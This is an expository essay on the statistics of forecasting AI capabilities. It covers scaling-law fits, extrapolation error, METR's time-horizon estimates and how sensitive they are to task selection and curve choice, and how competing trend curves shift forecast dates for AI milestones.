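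The Delphi data allow a check on extrapolation, because the developers later trained seven larger systems, the largest with 333 times the compute of any run used for fitting. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law missed the losses of these seven by an average of 0.149 nats (the usual unit of loss). That is a large error, since the terms for finite model size and finite data in the corrected Chinchilla fit add up to only about 0.16 nats at Chinchilla's own scale. The loss was still predictable over this distance, as the Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats and a learned extrapolator by half that.

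### Why the floor is so hard to estimate

When a fitted curve is extrapolated far beyond the data, the floor E makes up most of the predicted loss, yet small runs constrain E less than any other parameter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) repeated a fit on independent samples of 128 runs, using models with 4 to 34 million weights. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data, but the estimates of the floor varied greatly.

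Whether the fitted curves share a floor can reverse a practical conclusion. The same team compared two designs for a transformer, the standard architecture for language systems. The older design, post-norm, and the newer one, pre-norm, place the normalization layers differently. The curves implied that post-norm would eventually win at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The team chose pre-norm, partly because it scaled better near the data, where the curves are most reliable.

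The choice of formula also affects the estimated floor on loss. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 runs on computer code. The Chinchilla law gave a floor of 0.22 with an average error of 1.03%, while Farseer, a more flexible formula, gave a floor of zero with an average error of 0.82%. A difference in error of about 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence about whether loss can fall to zero.

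### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Two years before Chinchilla, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, compared with 0.50 for Chinchilla. If compute rises a thousandfold, the best size rises about 155-fold under Kaplan's law but only about 32-fold under Chinchilla's. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which, by Chinchilla's standard, were too large for the amount of text their developers trained them on.

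In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to find out why Kaplan's scaling exponent differed from Chinchilla's. They copied Kaplan's set-up and then changed it in steps. At each step they refitted the exponent and extrapolated to the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

| Set-up | Exponent (95% interval) | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's compute, in weights |
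|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 3 trillion (3 to 4 trillion) |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 787 billion (630 to 916 billion) |
| Shorter warmup for small systems | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 292 billion (249 to 355 billion) |
| Learning rate lowered over each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 183 billion (152 to 240 billion) |
| Constant learning rate, settings tuned for each size | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 77 billion (70 to 86 billion) |

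The replication produced an exponent of 0.835 instead of 0.73 because Kaplan's team had adjusted theirs. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 to correct for using the same batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) in every run.

The predicted sizes in the table differ by a factor of about 40 and the exponents' intervals barely overlap, even though each exponent looks precise and a power law explained more than 99% of the variation in best size in every row. A set-up that affects small systems differently from large ones changes the slope, and resampling runs from that set-up can't reveal the change.

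Kaplan's team left the last layer out of its compute count. Porian and colleagues calculate that this undercounts compute by about 10% for their larger models and 90% for their smallest. Because the error shrinks as models grow, it bends the relation between compute and optimal model size, so the slope of a line fitted to small models will not hold for larger ones. Warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, had a similar effect. Kaplan's team used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, and small models were often still warming up when they had seen as much text as they needed.

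Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis with a different method. They simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale, counting weights as Kaplan did, and obtained exponents close to Kaplan's. In statistical terms, Kaplan's exponent was roughly a pseudo-true value. It described small systems well under one set-up, and people then used it to plan large ones.

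The number of training settings tried at each model size may matter more than how the weights are counted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, six ways of counting weights all gave reasonable laws for the loss, but with only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, the researchers could not see a scaling law at all. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law. Small systems are more sensitive to their settings: at 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came within a small fixed distance of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes every size equally lightly will therefore tend to overstate the losses of the smallest systems most, which makes the curve too steep.

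### What extra terms do to the forecast

The Chinchilla law is also known to fail outside the conditions it was designed for. Its predicted loss approaches infinity as the amount of training text approaches zero, although a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. The law cannot represent overfitting, where a large model memorizes a small dataset and does worse on new text. It also treats repeated text the same as new text.

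Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that deals with all three:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a system that guesses uniformly among all tokens, which the analyst can calculate in advance. T is the total number of tokens the system sees, including repeats, and D now counts only distinct tokens. The last term in h represents overfitting and grows with the system's size. When text is plentiful and h is small, the formula is very close to the Chinchilla law.

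The new formula was compared with five others on nine datasets, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data, usually about a tenth of the total. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the tenth of the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, its error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla law. On the Farseer dataset of 400 runs, the errors were 0.5% and 2.2%. But on small systems trained on simple children's stories, the new formula's error was 18%, slightly worse than the Chinchilla law's 17% and well above the 8% of another formula.

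Bryant and Liu also tested their formula on seven large runs outside the Farseer dataset, a test they call far extrapolation. Their formula did about as well as Farseer's own and much better than the Chinchilla law. But these runs used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the dataset. The test shows that extra terms can remove an error that already appears just past the data, but it provides little evidence about extrapolating 300-fold.

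Extra terms also make the parameters harder to estimate. The new formula has eight free parameters instead of five, and Bryant and Liu say the floor is the hardest to identify. On one dataset, from the Kaplan-style runs of Porian and colleagues, their interval for the floor runs from zero to 2.17 nats.

Other formulas have also outperformed the Chinchilla law. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the size and text terms to a fitted power, and this one extra parameter cut the error on 112 high-compute held-out runs by a factor of 3.9, to 0.6%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that its formula fits its own data better than Bryant and Liu's does, and tests the formula's extrapolation on three runs with twice the compute. These results are good evidence that the Chinchilla law is misspecified, even for the loss of ordinary language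 models. They don't show which formula should replace it, because each comparison used different runs and most extrapolated only a short way.

Bryant and Liu warn against using the bootstrap for prediction intervals because it misses any error caused by a wrong formula, as it does for METR's doubling time. They instead fit the formula to the runs that used less compute, record its errors on the runs that used more, repeat this with different cut-offs, and set the width of the interval from the recorded errors. This interval includes error from misspecification, but only as much as appeared over the distances tested. If the error grows with distance, as it did for the gentle bend in the thirty-system example, the interval will be too narrow for longer extrapolations.

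### From loss to benchmark score

Forecasters often use two fits to predict a benchmark score. The first predicts loss from compute, and the second, called the link, predicts the score from the loss. Some developers replace the overall loss with a measure of the probability the system gives to the correct answers.

The usual link is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L_mid)))

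Here b is the score at high loss, a is the total possible gain, L_mid is the loss at which the system has made half of that gain, and k sets the steepness.

On a multiple-choice test, b is above zero because a system that guesses among four options gets 25% right. Analysts can remove this floor by rescaling the score Q to (Q − Q_chance)/(1 − Q_chance), so that 40% on a four-option test becomes 0.2. Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny systems. They also dropped every run that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because such scores are mostly noise. Each benchmark therefore has a minimum amount of compute below which runs are nearly useless for forecasting.

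*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way around that minimum. The researchers give small systems hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that they get some answers right. They then fit a single law relating performance to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to predict how larger systems will perform with no help. This extracts information from runs that would otherwise score near zero, but it adds the assumption that hints and compute combine in the way the formula specifies.

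A two-stage forecast also compounds errors. Suppose the link for a four-option test has b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L_mid = 1.945. The two nearly identical curves from the earlier example predicted losses of 1.97 and 1.92. The link converts these to scores of 57% and 68%, so a 3% difference in predicted loss becomes a difference of 11 percentage points in predicted score. This example assumes the analyst knows the link exactly, but in practice analysts must also estimate k, a and L_mid, often from systems that are still on the lower part of the S.

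Krajewski and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting several methods to runs of up to 6×10²¹ operations and predicting the scores of larger ones. Predicting scores directly from compute with their power law gave an average relative error of 2.0%. Two-stage methods gave 6.4% with a logistic link and 6.7% with a linear one, even though the link fit closely, with loss explaining more than 95% of the variation in scores.

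### Breaks in the curve

Smooth formulas also fail when a trend changes direction. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken neural scaling law, published in 2023, which joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, the score Q depends on compute C as follows:

Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The break occurs at compute d, and f sets how gradual it is. When C is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1, so Q − a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. When C is far above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁).

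This formula describes past breaks well, but it cannot predict a future one. If every run lies far below d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1 whatever the value of c₁, so the data contain practically no information about the slope after the break. More runs in the same range would not help.

The more flexible broken law did not clearly improve the forecasts of Krajewski and colleagues. It fitted their smaller runs more closely than the power law did, but its relative error on the larger runs was 2.7%, compared with 2.0% for the power law. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The broken law's error was 0.3 percentage points on WebQS, a set of factual questions, compared with 1.7 for the power law, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its error was 8.1 points, compared with 5.6. A forecaster could not have known in advance which formula to use for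 which benchmark.

### How often a simple law holds

Lourie and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple scaling laws held in only 39% of cases, or 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study. The other 28 tasks didn't follow these laws for several reasons. On some, performance fell as systems got larger, or rose at first and then fell. Others showed no trend or too much noise. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then rose suddenly, so the flat part can't be used to predict the rise.

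They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, and three scaled differently between the groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell with scale in one group's data but closely followed a scaling law in the other's. The groups had used different formats, with different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend, apparently because its systems covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss also matters. For CoQA, a question-answering test, switching that text from web pages to code reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

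Krajewski and colleagues published their results five months later as a challenge to this pessimism, but the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski's team trained all its own models with one recipe, kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed, studied twelve popular benchmarks and ignored scores close to chance. Lourie's team used a larger and more varied set of tasks without similar restrictions. The 39% is therefore a reasonable warning against picking a task and assuming a simple law, but it isn't an estimate of how often a careful developer's forecast would fail. It also comes from a single collection of tasks, and Lourie's team expected that better methods might raise it.

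*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) handles irregular scaling by training a neural network to extrapolate scores instead of fitting a simple formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic laws.

### Where prediction works well

Forecasts are most accurate for loss, or quantities close to it, in tightly controlled experiments. Porian and colleagues corrected Kaplan's set-up, then extrapolated the optimal model size over a more than 20,000-fold increase in compute. They predicted 77 billion parameters, close to the 70 billion DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

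Benchmark scores can also be predictable when they average over many problems and are well above chance. Krajewski and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems, extrapolated from runs that used about a thousandth of the compute. The average improved smoothly, though larger systems sometimes did worse on individual problems. In experiments by Krajewski and colleagues, the power law's error was half a percentage point on SciQ, a set of science questions, but more than ten times that on GSM8K.

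These forecasts hold only for the training recipe they were fitted to. When Krajewski and colleagues trained systems only on general web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and a law fitted to their original data mixture would have predicted those scores badly. Their laws also describe systems immediately after the main training run, but almost every system the public uses has had further training, which can shift its scores.

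A developer who only wants to choose between two designs may not need to forecast scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that systems trained on the same text have about the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. If so, the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, even if nobody can predict which abilities come with it. Comparing losses doesn't tell a forecaster when AI systems will be able to do a particular task. Even the successful studies are incomplete for that purpose, because Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals.

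## Measuring capability: the model behind each data point

Developers can measure training loss directly, but METR has to estimate an AI system's time horizon by fitting a curve to the system's passes and failures on tasks. Each point on the time-horizon chart is therefore the output of a statistical model, which can be misspecified before anyone draws a trend line through the points.

### From passes and failures to hours

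METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are very short, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. None would take a person more than 30 hours.

METR measures a task's human time by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If no usable attempts exist, an expert estimates the time. These conventions affect the result. Thomas Kwa, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than geometric means.

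Each AI system attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve for each system separately:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the probability that the system passes a task with human time t. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a tenfold increase in human time multiplies the odds of failure by about four. METR fits h and β by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

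Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the fitted curve. For Claude Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Both horizons come from the same two parameters, so the 80% figure isn't independent evidence. Kwa points out that a system can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on the long tasks it usually fails, because the extra passes flatten the curve.

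METR computes the confidence interval for each horizon by bootstrapping over task families, tasks and attempts, as it does for the doubling time. The horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the interval's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But every refit uses a logistic curve and treats the human completion times as exact, so the interval doesn't account for errors in the curve's shape or in those times.

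Adding more tasks would help more than repeating attempts at the same ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that, across all systems, 83% of sets of repeated attempts were either all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that the logistic model predicts if attempts are independent. The time a task takes people evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular system. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that ignoring this variation in difficulty makes the 80% horizons wrong by about a factor of ten.

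### Why the strongest systems depend most on the curve

If a system's horizon is near the middle of the suite's range, the suite has many tasks shorter than that horizon and many longer. The system passes most of the shorter ones and fails most of the longer ones, so any sensible falling curve crosses 50% at roughly the same task length. The suite has few tasks longer than the horizons of the strongest systems. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 still gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, so the suite barely covers the lower half of the curve.

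The estimated horizon then depends heavily on the steepness, β. Suppose a system passes 70% of three-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. A logistic curve through that point crosses 50% at about 12 hours if β is 0.6 and at about seven hours if β is 0.95.

Very short tasks help to determine the slope β, so they affect the estimate for tasks thousands of times longer. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood three times as much as one where it predicted 90%. Maximum likelihood therefore favors a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length.

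Alexander Barry showed the effect in a March 2026 study for METR. He changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass, which can only improve a system's record. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon still fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

An error in METR's analysis had also flattened the curves. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a regularization penalty on β² that pulled every β towards zero. This raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

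Where tasks are scarce, the choice of curve can matter even for a system well inside the suite's range. In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, although the leading systems' horizons lay in that range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

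The same post shows that average scores, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed β are enough to recover the exponential trend. If tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, each doubling of the horizon adds about 7.5 percentage points to the average score. Exponential growth in horizons then requires scores to rise steadily from year to year, which no choice of curve guarantees. This supports a METR employee's reply that many other curves give the same trend. shash42's suspicion that the trend follows almost automatically from the logistic assumption therefore goes too far. The post's stronger point is that a time horizon contains little information beyond the average score and the task lengths.

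### What changes under other reasonable choices

Barry refitted the data with eleven other methods. Some kept the logistic curve but gave all systems the same steepness or capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for careless failures. Others used curves with thicker tails or estimated the shape from the data. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

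To compare the methods, he left out one task family at a time and predicted each system's results on it. The logistic curve with a shared steepness did best, which suggests that estimating a separate β for each system adds more noise than information. Several other methods, including METR's own, did almost as well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 over one that is a third shorter.

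The choice of tasks had a larger effect on this system. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could in principle have trained on it. Leaving out the public tasks changed most systems' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the handful of RE-Bench problems. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate, since the system seems unusually good at optimization problems of this kind.

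The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common across the suite, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so a system that passes them looks more capable than it is.

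Barry tried to remove this bias with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36% but had little effect on systems before Claude Opus 4.5. SIMEX is itself an extrapolation that assumes a functional form, here an exponential, and its result is very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise as he thinks the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. A simpler check, which treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

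| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Same steepness for all systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

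Barry finds that most variants of the 50% horizon stay inside the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, including the last row, though only just. This is only partly reassuring, because the interval is wide due to the suite having few long tasks, and it doesn't account for what makes the variants differ. Most of the variants also lower the 50% horizon, whereas chance variation in the tasks could move it either way. A forecaster who treats 12 hours as the middle of the plausible range is therefore probably starting too high.

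### Equal ratios are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. If that is right, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and equal distances up the time-horizon chart represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems.

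They began with the logistic curve that has the same steepness for all systems, and replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the system's ability, and f is the spline that converts human time into difficulty, constrained to increase. All 26 systems share one f. Barry had tried a separate spline for each system, but this didn't improve the predictions, probably because a single system has too few results to determine a flexible curve.

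Their other model uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each task's difficulty is the value of f at its human time, plus a deviation shared by its task family and a deviation specific to the task. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and repeated attempts by one system at the same task no longer count as independent evidence.

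To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states their true probabilities. Both new models beat the shared-steepness curve on all twelve combinations of four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. The advantage came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, there was too little data to establish a difference, and for the strongest the three fits were nearly identical.

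The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task is only slightly harder for AI systems than a typical two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

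A flat stretch in f can also make the horizon grow faster even though AI progress has not sped up. Suppose that ability rises at a constant rate, which normally doubles the horizon twice a year, and that f is a quarter as steep as usual between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon then doubles eight times a year in that range, so systems cross it in about six months instead of two years. Growth returns to normal afterwards.

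METR's chart shows no such jump because a straight-line f rules it out. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons, on a logarithmic scale, are almost exactly a rescaled version of the abilities α from their item response model (R² = 0.996). In effect, the chart plots ability and labels it in hours, using a conversion that is inaccurate between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in METR's final estimates.

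The conversion matters most to a forecast where there are no data. Predicting that AI systems will reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, requires a value of f at 167 hours, and the suite's tasks stop at 30. If f is flat beyond 30 hours, horizons will leap even if ability keeps growing as before, whereas if f is steep, they will stall. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue, and the existing points cannot test whether it does. METR added the last point to the chart in May 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the capabilities most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

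### Errors of level and errors of slope

How much a measurement error harms a forecast depends on whether the error is the same for all systems. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on the logarithmic scale but leaves the doubling time unchanged. The forecast date for every horizon then shifts by the same amount, which is the error in doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

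In a reanalysis posted on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold systematic error, which would shift every forecast date by about eight months at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about four months at the more recent 109 days. The reanalysis also found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Barry's adjustment for noise lowers horizons for the strongest systems, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

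Changing the kind of task can shift the level much further. According to Kwa, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because AI systems perceive images poorly. If both grow at the long-run rate, the screen-based horizons trail by about three to three and a half years.

An error that grows with capability changes the slope of the trend line, so it distorts forecasts more the further ahead they reach. The regularization mistake did this by lowering the horizons of weak systems and raising those of strong ones. The bias from noisy human times also grows with capability, since it appears only near the end of the suite.

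Such errors make little difference to the slope over the whole period since 2019. Kwa notes that the tasks' human times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR's times were correct for the shortest tasks but gradually rose to double the true value for the longest, the error would add one doubling to those 13 and change the doubling time by about 8%. This fits ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time barely changed.

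That reassurance doesn't apply to recent changes in the slope, which rest on a much smaller range. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The distortion could be large. The estimated horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is 2.3 doublings, or one every four months. If METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but twice the true value for five-hour tasks, the real gain would be 1.3 doublings, or one every seven months, which is close to the long-run trend.

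Two systems are a crude basis for a growth rate, and nobody has shown that the long tasks' times are wrong by that much. Still, Barry could not rule out that noise in the human times inflates the leading systems' horizons so much that they should be cut by up to 60%, and correcting a twofold error would take a cut of only 50%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, that bias would instead make the chart understate growth.

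A change in doubling time affects a forecast much more than a shift in level does. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about 7.4 doublings. That takes two and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than four years if it doubles every seven.

### Scales with no natural unit

Human time at least gives the chart a unit that exists outside the model, which other measures of progress lack. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score per system. Because the index doesn't tie ability to any outside quantity, it can include benchmarks for which nobody has measured human times. Nguyen and Fithian say the lack of an outside unit also makes the index harder to interpret.

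The unit of such an index comes from the model's assumptions. In the simplest item response model, the probability that a system with ability α passes a question of difficulty θ is

e^α / (e^α + e^θ)

Adding the same number to every α and θ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The shape of the scale is a convention too. An analyst could define ability as x = e^α and difficulty as y = e^θ, which turns the formula into x/(x + y). The predicted probabilities are still the same, so test results cannot be used to choose between the two scales. But if α rises by the same amount each year, x grows exponentially, so whether progress is linear or exponential depends on which of the two the analyst plots.

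The choice of scale matters when someone extrapolates with a straight line. Suppose that α is 0, 1 and 2 in three successive years. A straight line through these values reaches 5 three years later, which gives the system an even chance on a question of difficulty 5. On the other scale, the abilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. A least-squares line through those values reaches about 16.5 in the same year, which gives the system only a 10% chance on the same question. The second line fits its three points less well, so these data favour the first, but data from a short, noisy series might not.

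The selection of benchmarks also affects the index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version restricted to software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A steady annual gain in the overall index, like the 0.55 units a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measures progress on one mix of tests on one scale. To forecast what AI systems will be able to do, an analyst has to convert the index back into success rates on particular tasks, which requires another fitted curve.

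## Choosing the shape of the trend over time

Even if every point on METR's chart were exact, a forecaster would still have to choose a curve to extend. On the chart's logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, bends upwards, while an S-shaped curve levels off towards a ceiling. All three curves can pass close to the existing points, but extending them leads to dates for highly capable AI that differ by years.

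### Four curves that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four curves to the results from METR's 2026 task suite. Moss's item response model gives each AI system an ability score, and the curves describe how that score changes with the release date t. Because task difficulty in the model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, a steady rise in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

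| Curve | Ability at date t | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + b·t | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | a + b·t^k | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
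| Saturating | a + M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are average estimates for 50% success, with 95% credible intervals. The quadratic is superexponential when c is above zero. The power law is straight when k is 1 and bends upwards when k is larger. Under the saturating curve, ability stays below a + M and is halfway through its rise at t₀. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, had linked that horizon to the automation of coding.

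The linear and quadratic curves give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. For the 125-year horizon, each curve's average date lies outside the other's interval. The power law, which includes the straight line as a special case, has the widest interval of the three, at just over four years. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exact.

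To compare the fits, Moss used a leave-one-out score. For each result y, the score takes the probability that the model would have given to y if the analyst had fitted it to all the other results. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

score = Σ log p(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ)

A higher score means better predictions. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points. If there were 3,000 results, for example, a 6-point difference would mean the best curve gave the average result a probability only 0.2% higher than the worst curve did. The curves' predicted probabilities also matched the actual success rates about equally well.

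The score measures how well a curve predicts a left-out result, which is much easier than forecasting. When the analyst leaves out one result, the data still include the same system's results on other tasks and the results of systems released before and after it. A curve can therefore score well but poorly predict the results of systems released three years later.

Changing the curve shifts the dates more than defining success more strictly does. The linear curve reaches 125 years in December 2032 for 80% success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, and in August 2034 for 80% success on a randomly chosen task, which may be unusually hard. The quadratic curve reaches 125 years in February 2030 and December 2030, respectively.

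METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of Moss's curves would probably fit the older systems badly. One of them guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The objection was reasonable, because a bend is much easier to detect in a longer series. But when Moss refitted the curves to all the data, the scores differed by only about 3 points. Adding the older systems introduced a visible kink where growth sped up, and no single smooth curve followed it well. Moss did not try two straight lines joined at the kink, and preferred to forecast from the newer data alone.

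Both a straight line and a quadratic can forecast badly when the trend has a kink. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months from the start of 2019 to the start of 2024, then every 3.6 months until the start of 2027, with releases spread evenly over the eight years. If the faster pace continues, a straight line fitted to all the data will be 5.2 doublings too low by the start of 2030. A quadratic will be 2.1 doublings too high, because it keeps accelerating although the real pace changed only once. The quadratic would still look like a good fit, because it stays within about 0.7 doublings of the real trend throughout the data.

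### How the start date changes the slope

Forecasters who accept a straight line still have to decide where it begins. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gives three doubling times for METR's data, each for a different period. The table below compares them with METR's and Moss's, and shows how long the horizon would take at each pace to grow from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, to a working month of 167 hours.

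| Period and analyst | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, ryan_greenblatt | 210 days | 3.3-fold | 26 months |
| 2019 to 2025, METR | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 months |
| 2024 only, ryan_greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9-fold | 23 months |
| 2025 up to August, ryan_greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 17 months |
| 2026 suite, Moss | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
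| Since 2024, METR | 109 days | 10-fold | 14 months |

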